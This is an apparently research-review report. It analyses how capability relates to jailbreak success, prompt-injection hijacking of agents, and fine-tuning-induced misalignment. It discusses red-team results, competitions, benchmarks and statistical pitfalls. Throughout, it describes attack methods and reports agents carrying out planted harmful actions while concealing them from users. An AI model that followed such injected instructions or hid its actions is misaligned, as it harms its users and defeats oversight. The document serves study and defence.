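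The closed targets also faced fewer of the attacks, which can bias the comparison. If a success with any attack counts, facing fewer attacks can make a model look more robust. Suppose two independent attacks each succeed on 30% of requests. A model that faces both will fail on 51% of requests, while an equally robust model that faces only one will fail on 30%. If the results are averaged instead, the bias depends on which attacks are missing. The closed targets include some of the most capable models in the study, so a bias that lowered their ASR would make the trend look steeper.

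Their MMLU-Pro scores also came from outside sources, which may have run the test differently. Small differences matter at this end of the scale. Recording a model's score as 0.87 instead of 0.85 lowers the odds of success implied by the median slope by about 25% (calculated here).

Every frontier target was also more capable than every attacker, so the study never tested a frontier model against an attacker of equal ability. The forecast for a target scoring 0.90 describes almost exactly that situation, and it relies on results from weaker targets that faced attackers at their own level.

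Finally, as with the safety benchmarks, capability is confounded with age because more capable models tend to be newer. The four attack methods stayed the same while developers could train against them. ASR might therefore fall because developers have learned to defend against these particular attacks, in which case new attacks could restore it. Comparing small new models with large old ones that have the same MMLU-Pro score would help separate capability from age.

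### Are human red-teamers losing their edge?

Frontier models have become much harder for experts to jailbreak, consistent with the forecast. Xander Davies leads a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute that looks for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work across many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. A UK government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

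Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. Davies had not yet seen evidence that the main driver was smarter models understanding the situation well enough to withhold harmful information, as some people in the field had expected. Results from a single model support this view. The team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general capability is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the 30-fold difference, which Davies credits to dedicated work on a narrow set of dangerous requests.

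Companies may also protect a model with *classifiers*, separate programs that flag harmful requests or answers, so an attacker who gets past the model's own refusals can still fail. A study that records only the model's MMLU-Pro score and the final ASR would wrongly attribute the classifier's effect to the model's capability.

Jailbreak resistance also differs widely between companies' models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions, sending several hundred thousand prompts with a toolkit it built to combine known jailbreak techniques automatically. It estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak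 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

That is at least a 240-fold difference between models that are all near the frontier (calculated here). Capability may explain part of it, but FAR.AI points to more than a year of investment in layered defences at the companies with the strongest results, and says that every weakness it found has a known remedy. A capable model can evidently still be easy to jailbreak if its developer hasn't used those remedies.

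Expert attackers still succeed. By December 2025, Davies and colleagues had jailbroken every model they had tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, has helped with cyberattacks in response to a universal jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

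These successes don't refute the forecast, because it concerns a much smaller effort. Panfilov and colleagues allow at most 25 attempts per request, while the British team has used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that refused. The lowest forecast in the table above, an ASR of 11%, would rise to 99% after 1,000 attempts if every attempt were independent and every request equally hard (calculated here). Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never succeed, so the actual figure would be lower. Still, experts could break a model in an afternoon even if its ASR in 25 attempts is low.

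Human skill also still adds to what automated attacks can achieve. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The attacker in the forecast has a fixed exam score and no tools, whereas the experts who test frontier models have software that generates attacks. Davies expects these experts' attacks to become more sophisticated whenever the defences improve.

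## Why do jailbreak studies disagree about the direction of the effect?

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak, whereas *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, found that they were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues mistakenly cite *Safetywashing* as agreeing with them. Both studies took their harmful requests from HarmBench, so the disagreement must come from the attacks, the scoring or the models.

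### Checking the sign

Ren and colleagues report negative correlations because they count failed attacks, as their footnote on scoring indicates. The main text also says that a negative correlation means models become less safe as they become more capable, and the appendix labels the metric "attack failure rate". Reversing the sign gives correlations between capability and susceptibility of +0.31 for human-written jailbreak prompts, +0.43 for prompts written by a language model and +0.28 for prompts found by automatic optimisation.

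The results for base models, which haven't learned to refuse, offer another check. Among them, jailbreaks failed less often as capability rose, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.79. This makes sense if more capable base models are better at producing what the prompt asks for. If the scores had counted successful attacks instead, the same correlations would mean that more capable base models resisted harmful requests more often without any training to do so.

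Panfilov and colleagues probably mistook the negative numbers for correlations with ASR, the measure most jailbreak papers report. The citation doesn't support their own result as they claimed, though the result doesn't depend on it.

Even with the sign corrected, the evidence that capability makes models easier to jailbreak is weak. If we treat the 26 chat models as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are −0.08 to +0.63 for human-written prompts, +0.05 to +0.70 for model-written ones and −0.12 to +0.60 for optimised ones (calculated here). If we use training compute instead of the capability score, which is possible for 21 of the models, the correlations shrink to +0.15, +0.23 and +0.09. The capability intervals do exclude any correlation close to the −0.91 implied by the target trend in Panfilov and colleagues.

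### An earlier study found no relation

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the collection of requests that both studies used. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, whose members ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Robustness differed greatly between families, and they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

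This finding could be compatible with either of the later ones. If robustness depends mainly on the model family, the correlation between capability and susceptibility across all models will be negative if the robust families are near the top of the capability range and positive if they are near the bottom. This holds even if making a model larger has no effect within any family.

The mix of requests also affects the direction of the result. In the data from Ren and colleagues, the correlation between capability and susceptibility was highest for misinformation requests under every type of attack, at +0.36 to +0.57. For plain requests in the "general harm" category, it was −0.07. More capable models may write more convincing misinformation, or developers may train them less thoroughly to refuse it.

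### Plain requests and disguised ones

The clearest reversal comes from a study of models small enough to run on a phone. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. It used 70 harmful questions, asked both plainly and through a range of jailbreaks, and correlated each model's ASR with its MMLU score.

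| Attack | Susceptibility correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.71 |
| Request with an optimised string of odd text | −0.60 |
| Elaborate template with an optimised suffix | +0.55 |
| Conversation that leads up to the request | +0.54 |

All four correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for the 65 tests in the analysis. More capable small models were much better at refusing plain requests but worse at resisting the two disguised attacks. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that an elaborate jailbreak works only if the model can follow it, and that a weak model can't and says something irrelevant instead.

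Two models from the StableLM 2 family show the same reversal. The 1.6-billion-parameter model complied with 75.7% of plain requests, and the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 18.6%. With the elaborate template, the larger model complied more often, at 94.3% compared with 80.0% for the smaller one.

Comparing two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini comes closer to isolating one ability, because they are the same size but one can process much longer inputs. Their ASRs on plain requests were similar, at 14% and 17%. On three attacks that use long prompts or conversations, the long-input version had ASRs of 29%, 33% and 49%, compared with 16%, 17% and 37% for the other.

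Averaging over attacks can hide these opposing effects. Model size correlated only weakly with average ASR (+0.11, not significant), but its correlation with ASR under the elaborate template was +0.50. Even with the same models, a study that mostly used plain requests could report that more capable models are less susceptible, while one that mostly used disguised attacks could report the opposite.

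Alignment training is a more plausible explanation for the negative correlations than for the positive ones. It teaches models to refuse plain harmful requests, and the more capable models may have had more of it. But more refusal training should also make disguised attacks less successful, so it can't easily explain why they succeed more often against capable models.

Other kinds of post-training might explain it, though. Some of the small models come in two versions, one with an extra round of training on people's preferences between answers. That round usually raised ASR. For one model with 2 billion parameters, it raised ASR on plain requests from 18.6% to 45.7%. Wang, He and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal. If more capable models had more training of this kind, they could be easier to jailbreak for that reason.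 The researchers describe their analysis of causes as largely observational.

### Weak models that look safe

A model can score well on a jailbreak test because it is unable to give a harmful answer. The two MobiLlama models are hardly safe, since they complied with 53% and 64% of plain harmful requests, but the attack that builds up over a conversation succeeded against them only 1% and 9% of the time. Similarly, the elaborate template never worked on the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, but it worked 93% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter version.

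To test whether some model families resisted complex attacks because they lacked capability, Wang, He and colleagues had another model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The families that best resisted these attacks gave the least relevant answers and had the largest drop in relevance from plain requests to jailbreaks.

Incapacity probably also explains why Ren and colleagues found much higher correlations between capability and susceptibility for base models than for chat models. For plain harmful requests, the correlation was +0.66 for base models and +0.18 for chat models. A base model's main protection is its inability to produce a coherent answer, which it loses as it becomes more capable. Chat models depend less on this protection because they can also refuse.

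Mazeika and colleagues tried to separate ability from safety by counting any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the model wrote code that doesn't run. They made an exception for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the model had to output the actual text. On those requests, ASR rose in the largest models. The researchers suggest that smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

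Counting attempts solves only part of the problem, because a model that doesn't understand a disguised request won't attempt it and so still looks safe. This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the result can depend on these choices. A weak model and a strong model both understand every plain request, but the weak model understands 30% of disguised requests and the strong model 90%. The weak model complies with 80% of the harmful requests it understands, plain or disguised. The strong model complies with 40% of plain requests and 60% of the disguised requests it understands. When they comply, the weak model's answer is useful 40% of the time and the strong model's 90%.

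| Request and criterion | ASR, weak model | ASR, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, any attempt counts | 80% | 40% |
| Plain, answer must be useful | 32% | 36% |
| Disguised, any attempt counts | 24% | 54% |
| Disguised, answer must be useful | 10% | 49% |

The weak model is always more likely to comply with a request it understands, but it looks safer in three of the four rows. The last row is the right one for estimating how much harm an attacker could do, but not for finding out whether capable models are better at refusing.

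Evidence from much larger models suggests that the usefulness of answers does vary with capability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave Anthropic models science questions with and without jailbreaks. On average, jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but by only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it used its maximum amount of reasoning. The study measured how much ability a model keeps, not whether stronger models were easier to jailbreak. Still, a judge who counts only useful answers as successes will tend to find more of them against stronger models, even if weaker ones comply just as often.

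### Who decides what counts as success?

Different judges can give very different scores to the same attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second, a fine-tuned classifier, assigns each answer a risk score. The third, a language model, checks whether the answer is a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it is.

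| Attack type | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

(The keyword figures for fictional scenarios and persuasion are calculated here from the results for individual models.)

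Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the least successful according to the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contained neither a refusal nor any help. For fictional scenarios and persuasion, however, the language-model judge counted many more successes than the classifier.

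The choice of judge can shift the correlation between capability and susceptibility in either direction. Keyword matching counts a confused answer as a successful attack, which makes weak models look more susceptible. A judge that requires a specific and convincing answer counts it as a failed attack, which makes weak models look safer.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the three models' overall order did not change with the judge. Vicuna always had the highest ASR, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. But the order did change for individual attacks. In one attack, a language model repeatedly refines its prompt. The classifier gave Llama 2 the highest ASR on this attack, at 60%, compared with 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3. The language-model judge gave Llama 2 the lowest, at 8%, compared with 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3. A pooled study that used only this attack could find an effect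 in a different direction if it used a different judge.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text the target model could write shifted ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-style scoring common at the time. They fixed the length for all models and trained a new classifier to judge the answers.

### How many attempts?

Repeating a harmful request can raise ASR even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded on a single attempt. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the language-model judge. All of them did according to keyword matching, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes.

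Extra attempts raise every model's ASR, but they don't necessarily change which model has the lower ASR. If each attempt on a given model were independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, the model with the lower ASR after one attempt would also have the lower ASR after 25. The order can change when models differ in how their vulnerability varies across requests.

Suppose a weak model complies 40% of the time with half of the requests and never with the other half, while a strong model complies 5% of the time with every request. With one attempt per request, the attack success rates are 20% for the weak model and 5% for the strong one, so the strong model looks safer. With 25 attempts, the rates are 50% and 72%, so the weak model looks safer.

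Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time. When the researchers limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

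### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

The judge is unlikely to be the main reason Ren and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues disagree, because both built on HarmBench's tests. But their attacks were very different. Ren and colleagues sent the same fixed prompts to every model. Panfilov and colleagues used attackers that read the target's answers and revised their prompts, with up to 25 attempts. They then took the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against each target with any method.

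A fixed prompt that is too complicated for a weak model fails, whereas an attacker that adapts can try something simpler. Adaptation should therefore raise ASR most for weak models, making the correlation between capability and ASR more negative. Taking the best result from many attackers should have a similar effect, since only one of them needs to succeed against a weak target.

Fixed prompts don't always favour weak models, because developers can train against known attacks. Wang, He and colleagues trained three susceptible small models to resist the elaborate template. The template's ASR fell to zero, and the average ASR across all attacks fell from 58% to 10%, but the attack that builds up over a conversation worked almost as well as before. If the developers of the most capable models do more of this training, fixed prompts will make those models look more robust than they are.

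The two studies also cover different ranges of capability. Panfilov and colleagues report that ASR declines only gradually until the target's MMLU-Pro score approaches 0.62, the score of their strongest attacker, and falls steeply after that, where the target is more capable than the attacker. Ren and colleagues tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, and probably none of them scores that high. Over the range that both studies cover, Panfilov and colleagues found a gradual decline in susceptibility and Ren and colleagues found a weak increase with wide confidence intervals, so the studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

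The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their trend line explain little of the remaining disagreement. All four are in the Ren and colleagues sample, where their average capability score is −0.08, almost exactly the sample mean of zero. Unusually robust models in the middle of the range weaken both positive and negative correlations, but they can't turn a negative correlation positive. The steepest part of the decline depends on frontier models. Ren and colleagues did not attack these models, and Panfilov and colleagues tested them only with weaker attackers.

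## Are more capable AI agents harder to hijack?

Two public competitions have set skilled people against frontier models, with prizes for participants who got agents built on these models to misbehave.

Researchers call prompt injection *indirect* when it comes through material the agent reads, and *direct* when it comes through the chat, as a jailbreak does. Greater capability could make an agent harder or easier to hijack. The agent may be better at distinguishing its user's instructions from an attacker's, but also better at carrying out the attacker's.

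### The 2025 competition

The security company Gray Swan ran the first competition in March and April 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. For example, they tried to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records and a calendar assistant delete its user's events. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models, according to Gray Swan. Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones.

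The researchers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

Zou and colleagues plotted each model's average attack success rate on these attacks against its score on the GPQA science test. They saw a "non-negligible negative correlation", but concluded from individual models that the two had little or no consistent relation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097 for the same data. The institute concludes that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards, and that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into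 them.

### What an R² of 0.097 can rule out

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and ASR, since ASR falls as GPQA scores rise. If the plot includes all 19 benchmarked models and we treat them as independent, we calculate a 95% confidence interval of −0.67 to +0.17. With fewer models, the interval would be wider.

The data are therefore compatible with no relation, and also with a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to resist attack. The institute's phrase "minimal correlation" describes the estimate, but the true correlation may not be minimal. The data do rule out a relation as strong as the −0.91 implied by the target trend in Panfilov and colleagues. They also count against more capable agents being generally much easier to attack, since that would require a correlation well above +0.17.

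Nineteen models are too few to establish whether more capable agents are harder to hijack. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would still have about a 40% chance of not finding a statistically significant result. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31 would require about 80 models. Both estimates are this report's own calculations.

Zou and colleagues rely partly on comparisons between pairs of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but differ substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but isn't correspondingly more robust. Such pairs are common even when a correlation is real. With a correlation of −0.31, the more capable model would be more susceptible in about 40% of randomly chosen pairs. With −0.67, the figure would be 27%. Both percentages are this report's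 calculations and assume normal distributions.

Exceptions like these support the institute's practical advice, because a buyer who wants a secure agent can't rely on its GPQA score. The plot doesn't measure developers' effort, so the claim about effort needs other evidence. For that, the institute draws on its comparisons of how many hours experts need to break different models.

The plot also combines direct and indirect attacks. If capability helps against one and hurts against the other, as it did for plain and disguised requests to small models, the average could hide both effects.

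### The 2026 follow-up

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a second competition, limited to indirect attacks. The task was harder than in 2025 because, in most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

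The correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was −0.31 (p = 0.299). That p-value is consistent with an analysis of all 13 models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of −0.74 to +0.29 (our calculation). The estimate matches the one from 2025 but is even less certain.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took part in the analysis, similarly notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that models differed sharply and that the differences did not correlate uniformly with capability.

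Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models were more robust. ASR was 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The test conditions weren't quite the same, because Haiku ran with *thinking* (step-by-step reasoning before answering) switched on and the other two ran without it.

The thinking setting could also affect the overall correlation. The GPQA scores came from outside sources, which may have tested some models with thinking on, whereas attackers faced most models with it off. This mismatch would add error to the capability scores, which usually pulls a correlation towards zero.

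### How competitions can distort the comparison

In a competition, participants decide how many attacks each model faces, a number that researchers would set in a laboratory test. Part of the 2025 prize money rewarded the total number of successes, so anyone who found a weak model had a reason to keep attacking it and reuse what worked. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a slightly reworded attack still counted as a new one.

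In a hypothetical example, attackers succeed in 2% of attempts when they try new ideas and 20% when they reuse a proven attack. A model's attack success rate (ASR) is then 11% if half the attempts on it reuse a proven attack, but 3.8% if only a tenth do. Being open to a reusable attack is a real weakness, but how much it raises the ASR depends on how often attackers exploit it.

As a precaution, Gray Swan (2025) kept the models anonymous during the first competition, and in the second each participant saw them under random names. Most models in 2026 faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and ASR did not clearly correlate with the number of attackers. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, although for a few models they jumped when someone discovered an effective attack. A large distortion therefore seems unlikely, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about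 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on their choices.

Models also entered at different times. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had already practiced, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its ASR. GPT-5.1 joined halfway through the main part of the 2026 competition and missed the earlier scenarios. Late entrants tend to be new, capable models, and they face more experienced attackers, which could make capable models look more susceptible than they are.

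Three other models in 2026 could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. That matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in those scenarios, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with ordinary tools.

The benchmarks built from these competitions have a different bias, which favors models that did not compete, because each attack was included for having worked on one of the competing models. Newer models are less likely to have competed, which makes capability look more protective than it is.

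The 2026 benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Its 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. The benchmark included 344 of these attacks because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR on the rest would be about 37% (calculated here), so removing them would narrow the 29-point gap by at most eight points.

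Changing the mix of attacks can also change the correlation, even if the models stay the same, because it can widen or narrow the gaps between them. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. More of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark had beaten weak models, because participants had found more ways to beat those models. The 2025 benchmark drew almost equally on attacks against each model, with 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (calculated here).

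Later results on such benchmarks are even harder to interpret, because the organisers gave developers the data on attacks against their own models, and developers can train against the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. These gains may reflect greater capability, training against known attacks, or both.

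### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

Researchers can avoid the problem of uneven effort by writing the attacks themselves. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, with 56 attacks hidden in files, settings and other material the agent might read. They ran 19 models in the same basic agent program, giving 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the planted instructions. By that measure, ASR averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

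Across the 16 models that they plotted, ASR had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores. The three studies give very similar estimates (intervals calculated here):

| Study | Models | Capability score | Susceptibility correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | 19 | GPQA | −0.31 | −0.67 to +0.17 |
| 2026 competition | 13 | GPQA Diamond | −0.31 | −0.74 to +0.29 |
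| INFUSE | 16 | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 | −0.68 to +0.25 |

None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but their agreement is some evidence of a modest protective effect. Combining the studies as if they were independent gives a correlation of −0.30, with an interval from −0.55 to almost exactly zero (calculated here). The real uncertainty is greater because the same few developers made most of the models, so the studies are not independent.

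The INFUSE estimate is also less reliable than it looks. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest ASR because a spending limit cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness. The estimate leaves out GPT-5 (26.3% ASR) and GPT-5.4 (12.6%), two of the three models that completed the most tasks when not under attack.

The sign can even change with how we measure capability and attack success. INFUSE reports how often each agent's work passed automated tests when there was no attack, which directly measures its ability at these tasks. Across the 18 models with this figure, its correlation with the judge's ASR is +0.03. The researchers also ran automated checks for concrete signs of harm, such as a stolen file or an altered password, and the correlation with ASR measured by those checks is +0.53. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a capable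 model with the highest ASR by either measure, the correlations are −0.21 and +0.44 (all calculated here).

As with jailbreaks, weak agents look safer when a test counts only completed harm, as the automated checks usually do. The judge can also count failed attempts, but in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that human annotators had identified.

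### Studies that find a clearer trend

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, found that more capable models were clearly more secure. They collected attacks from 947 people, each randomly assigned to one of seven models so that attackers couldn't choose an easy target. They then ran the 210 best attacks on 34 models and compared the results with an index of how well models perform as agents. But the two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Model size made no meaningful difference.

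This study covers more models than either competition, but its attacks could make newer ones look harder to hijack. The researchers chose the attacks that worked best on average against the original seven models, several of which were older than the top-ranked models. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the selection of attacks, although the quality of the attacks mattered most.

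*When the Manual Lies* (2026), however, found that the most capable models were often the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. The top five followed the instructions in more than 89% of cases, while some weaker models failed to carry out all the steps the attack required. The models tested were older, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so the result may not apply to current frontier agents.

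Being less capable doesn't reliably protect an agent either. In INFUSE, Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, according to the judge, yet it had the third-highest attack success rate, at 29.9%. Many of the attacks needed only a simple command, which a weak agent can manage.

More recent models also show no simple ordering by capability. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested eight agents with the same planted instruction. Agents using GPT-5.6 and Claude models were nearly immune, while those using GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were measurably more susceptible. In one test on GPT-4o, moving the same attack to a better-chosen position also raised ASR from 38.8% to 77.1%. A benchmark that tests only one position could therefore miss much of an agent's vulnerability.

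### Longer runs and the limits of comparing models

In INFUSE, models that took more steps when there was no attack tended to have a higher ASR when there was one, with a correlation of about 0.50. An agent that takes more steps reads more material, so it might have more chances to encounter a planted instruction and follow it.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues then subtracted each model's averages from its results to compare runs by the same model. Across 21,532 runs, the correlation between length and successful attacks was about 0.00.

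A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. One agent averages ten steps per run and is hijacked by 10% of attacks, while another averages thirty steps and is hijacked by 30%, so ASR rises with run length across the two agents. But if each agent is hijacked as often in its short runs as in its long ones, the extra steps are probably not the cause. More likely, the agents differ in some other way that goes with longer runs.

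The contrast is not conclusive. The cross-model correlation is based on 15 models and has a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.81 (calculated here). An attack can also lengthen a run by adding work or shorten it by derailing the task, which could hide a real effect of run length. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest controlled experiments.

The same check is impossible for capability scores because a model's MMLU-Pro or GPQA score, unlike its run length, is the same in every run. The correlations of about −0.3 therefore come entirely from differences between models, and any of those differences, including safety training, could be responsible.

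Researchers can get closer to a within-model test by changing one feature of a model and attacking it again. For example, they can switch on reasoning, which often makes a model more capable. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning made most models more secure, but made two very small ones less secure. In the 2026 competition's benchmark, Kimi K2 had an ASR of 30% with thinking and 35% without. But Zou and colleagues found that reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and that giving o3-mini more time to reason had a negligible benefit.

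Training a model specifically to resist prompt injection had a much larger effect in INFUSE. Meta's SecAlign models are versions of Llama with this training, which lowered ASR on identical tasks and attacks from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Human attackers in the 2026 competition still supplied the benchmark with 217 attacks that had worked on the larger SecAlign model, compared with 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5.

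## Are larger or more capable models easier to corrupt by fine-tuning?

A fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights, while jailbreaks and prompt injection do not. Susceptibility to fine-tuning attacks may therefore depend on how quickly a model learns from examples, whether harmful or benign. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so they could be easier to corrupt.

Most studies of fine-tuning attacks compare models by size (number of parameters) rather than by capability score. Size and capability usually rise together within one series of models, but models of the same size from different developers or periods can differ in capability. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found in *TamperBench* (2026) that Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 45%, though both have about 8 billion parameters. A positive *size correlation* therefore means that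 larger models are more susceptible, but not necessarily that more capable models of the same size are.

### Insecure code and the very large models

In their study of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each copy of a model on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, then had it complete each of 240 sentence openings three times. The openings covered themes such as deception, power-seeking and violence. Subtracting the insecure-code copy's average alignment score from the secure-code copy's removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code would do.

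The size correlation of +0.67 mentioned earlier covers GPT-4o and 12 open models. But when the researchers trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed a statistically significant effect both times. Three others showed one with a single seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent misalignment requires more than about 200 billion parameters. Counting significant results is a poor way to find this threshold, because significance depends on noise as well as effect size. Averaged over both seeds, Llama-3.1-70B had a larger effect than Qwen3-235B (1.53 points against 1.12), but its results were noisier. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 1.82 points but reached significance with only one of the two seeds.

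Some of the paper's counts disagree. According to the abstract, the smallest model has 8 billion parameters, but the results include one with 4 billion. The two consistent, three inconsistent and six unaffected models add up to 11, not 12, because Llama-3.1-8B has results for only one seed. The share of training runs that produced misalignment is 28% in the main text and 30.4% (7 of 23) in an appendix.

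These slips hardly affect the conclusion. The published results for individual models don't reproduce the headline correlation, which is more puzzling. The correlation calculated here from those results is +0.79 with the number of parameters and +0.75 with its logarithm.

### What is left without them?

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, the two models with the largest effects, could be driving the correlation. The correlation is still +0.68 among the other 11 models, so those two don't fully explain it. But it falls to +0.32 when all four models with at least 200 billion parameters are excluded, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to +0.81 (calculated here from the results for individual models).

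The evidence for a size effect comes mostly from comparing four very large models with nine smaller ones. Two of the four are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

Models of equal size also differed greatly. The effect was 1.53 points in Llama-3.1-70B, but there was none in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (−0.02). DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion parameters, but the effect was twice as large in DeepSeek-V3.1.

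How the models rank by size also depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text they process. Schreiber and Goldstein count every parameter, reasoning that all of them may influence what the model learns. Counting only the active ones, about 37 billion and 22 billion, would put both models below the 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

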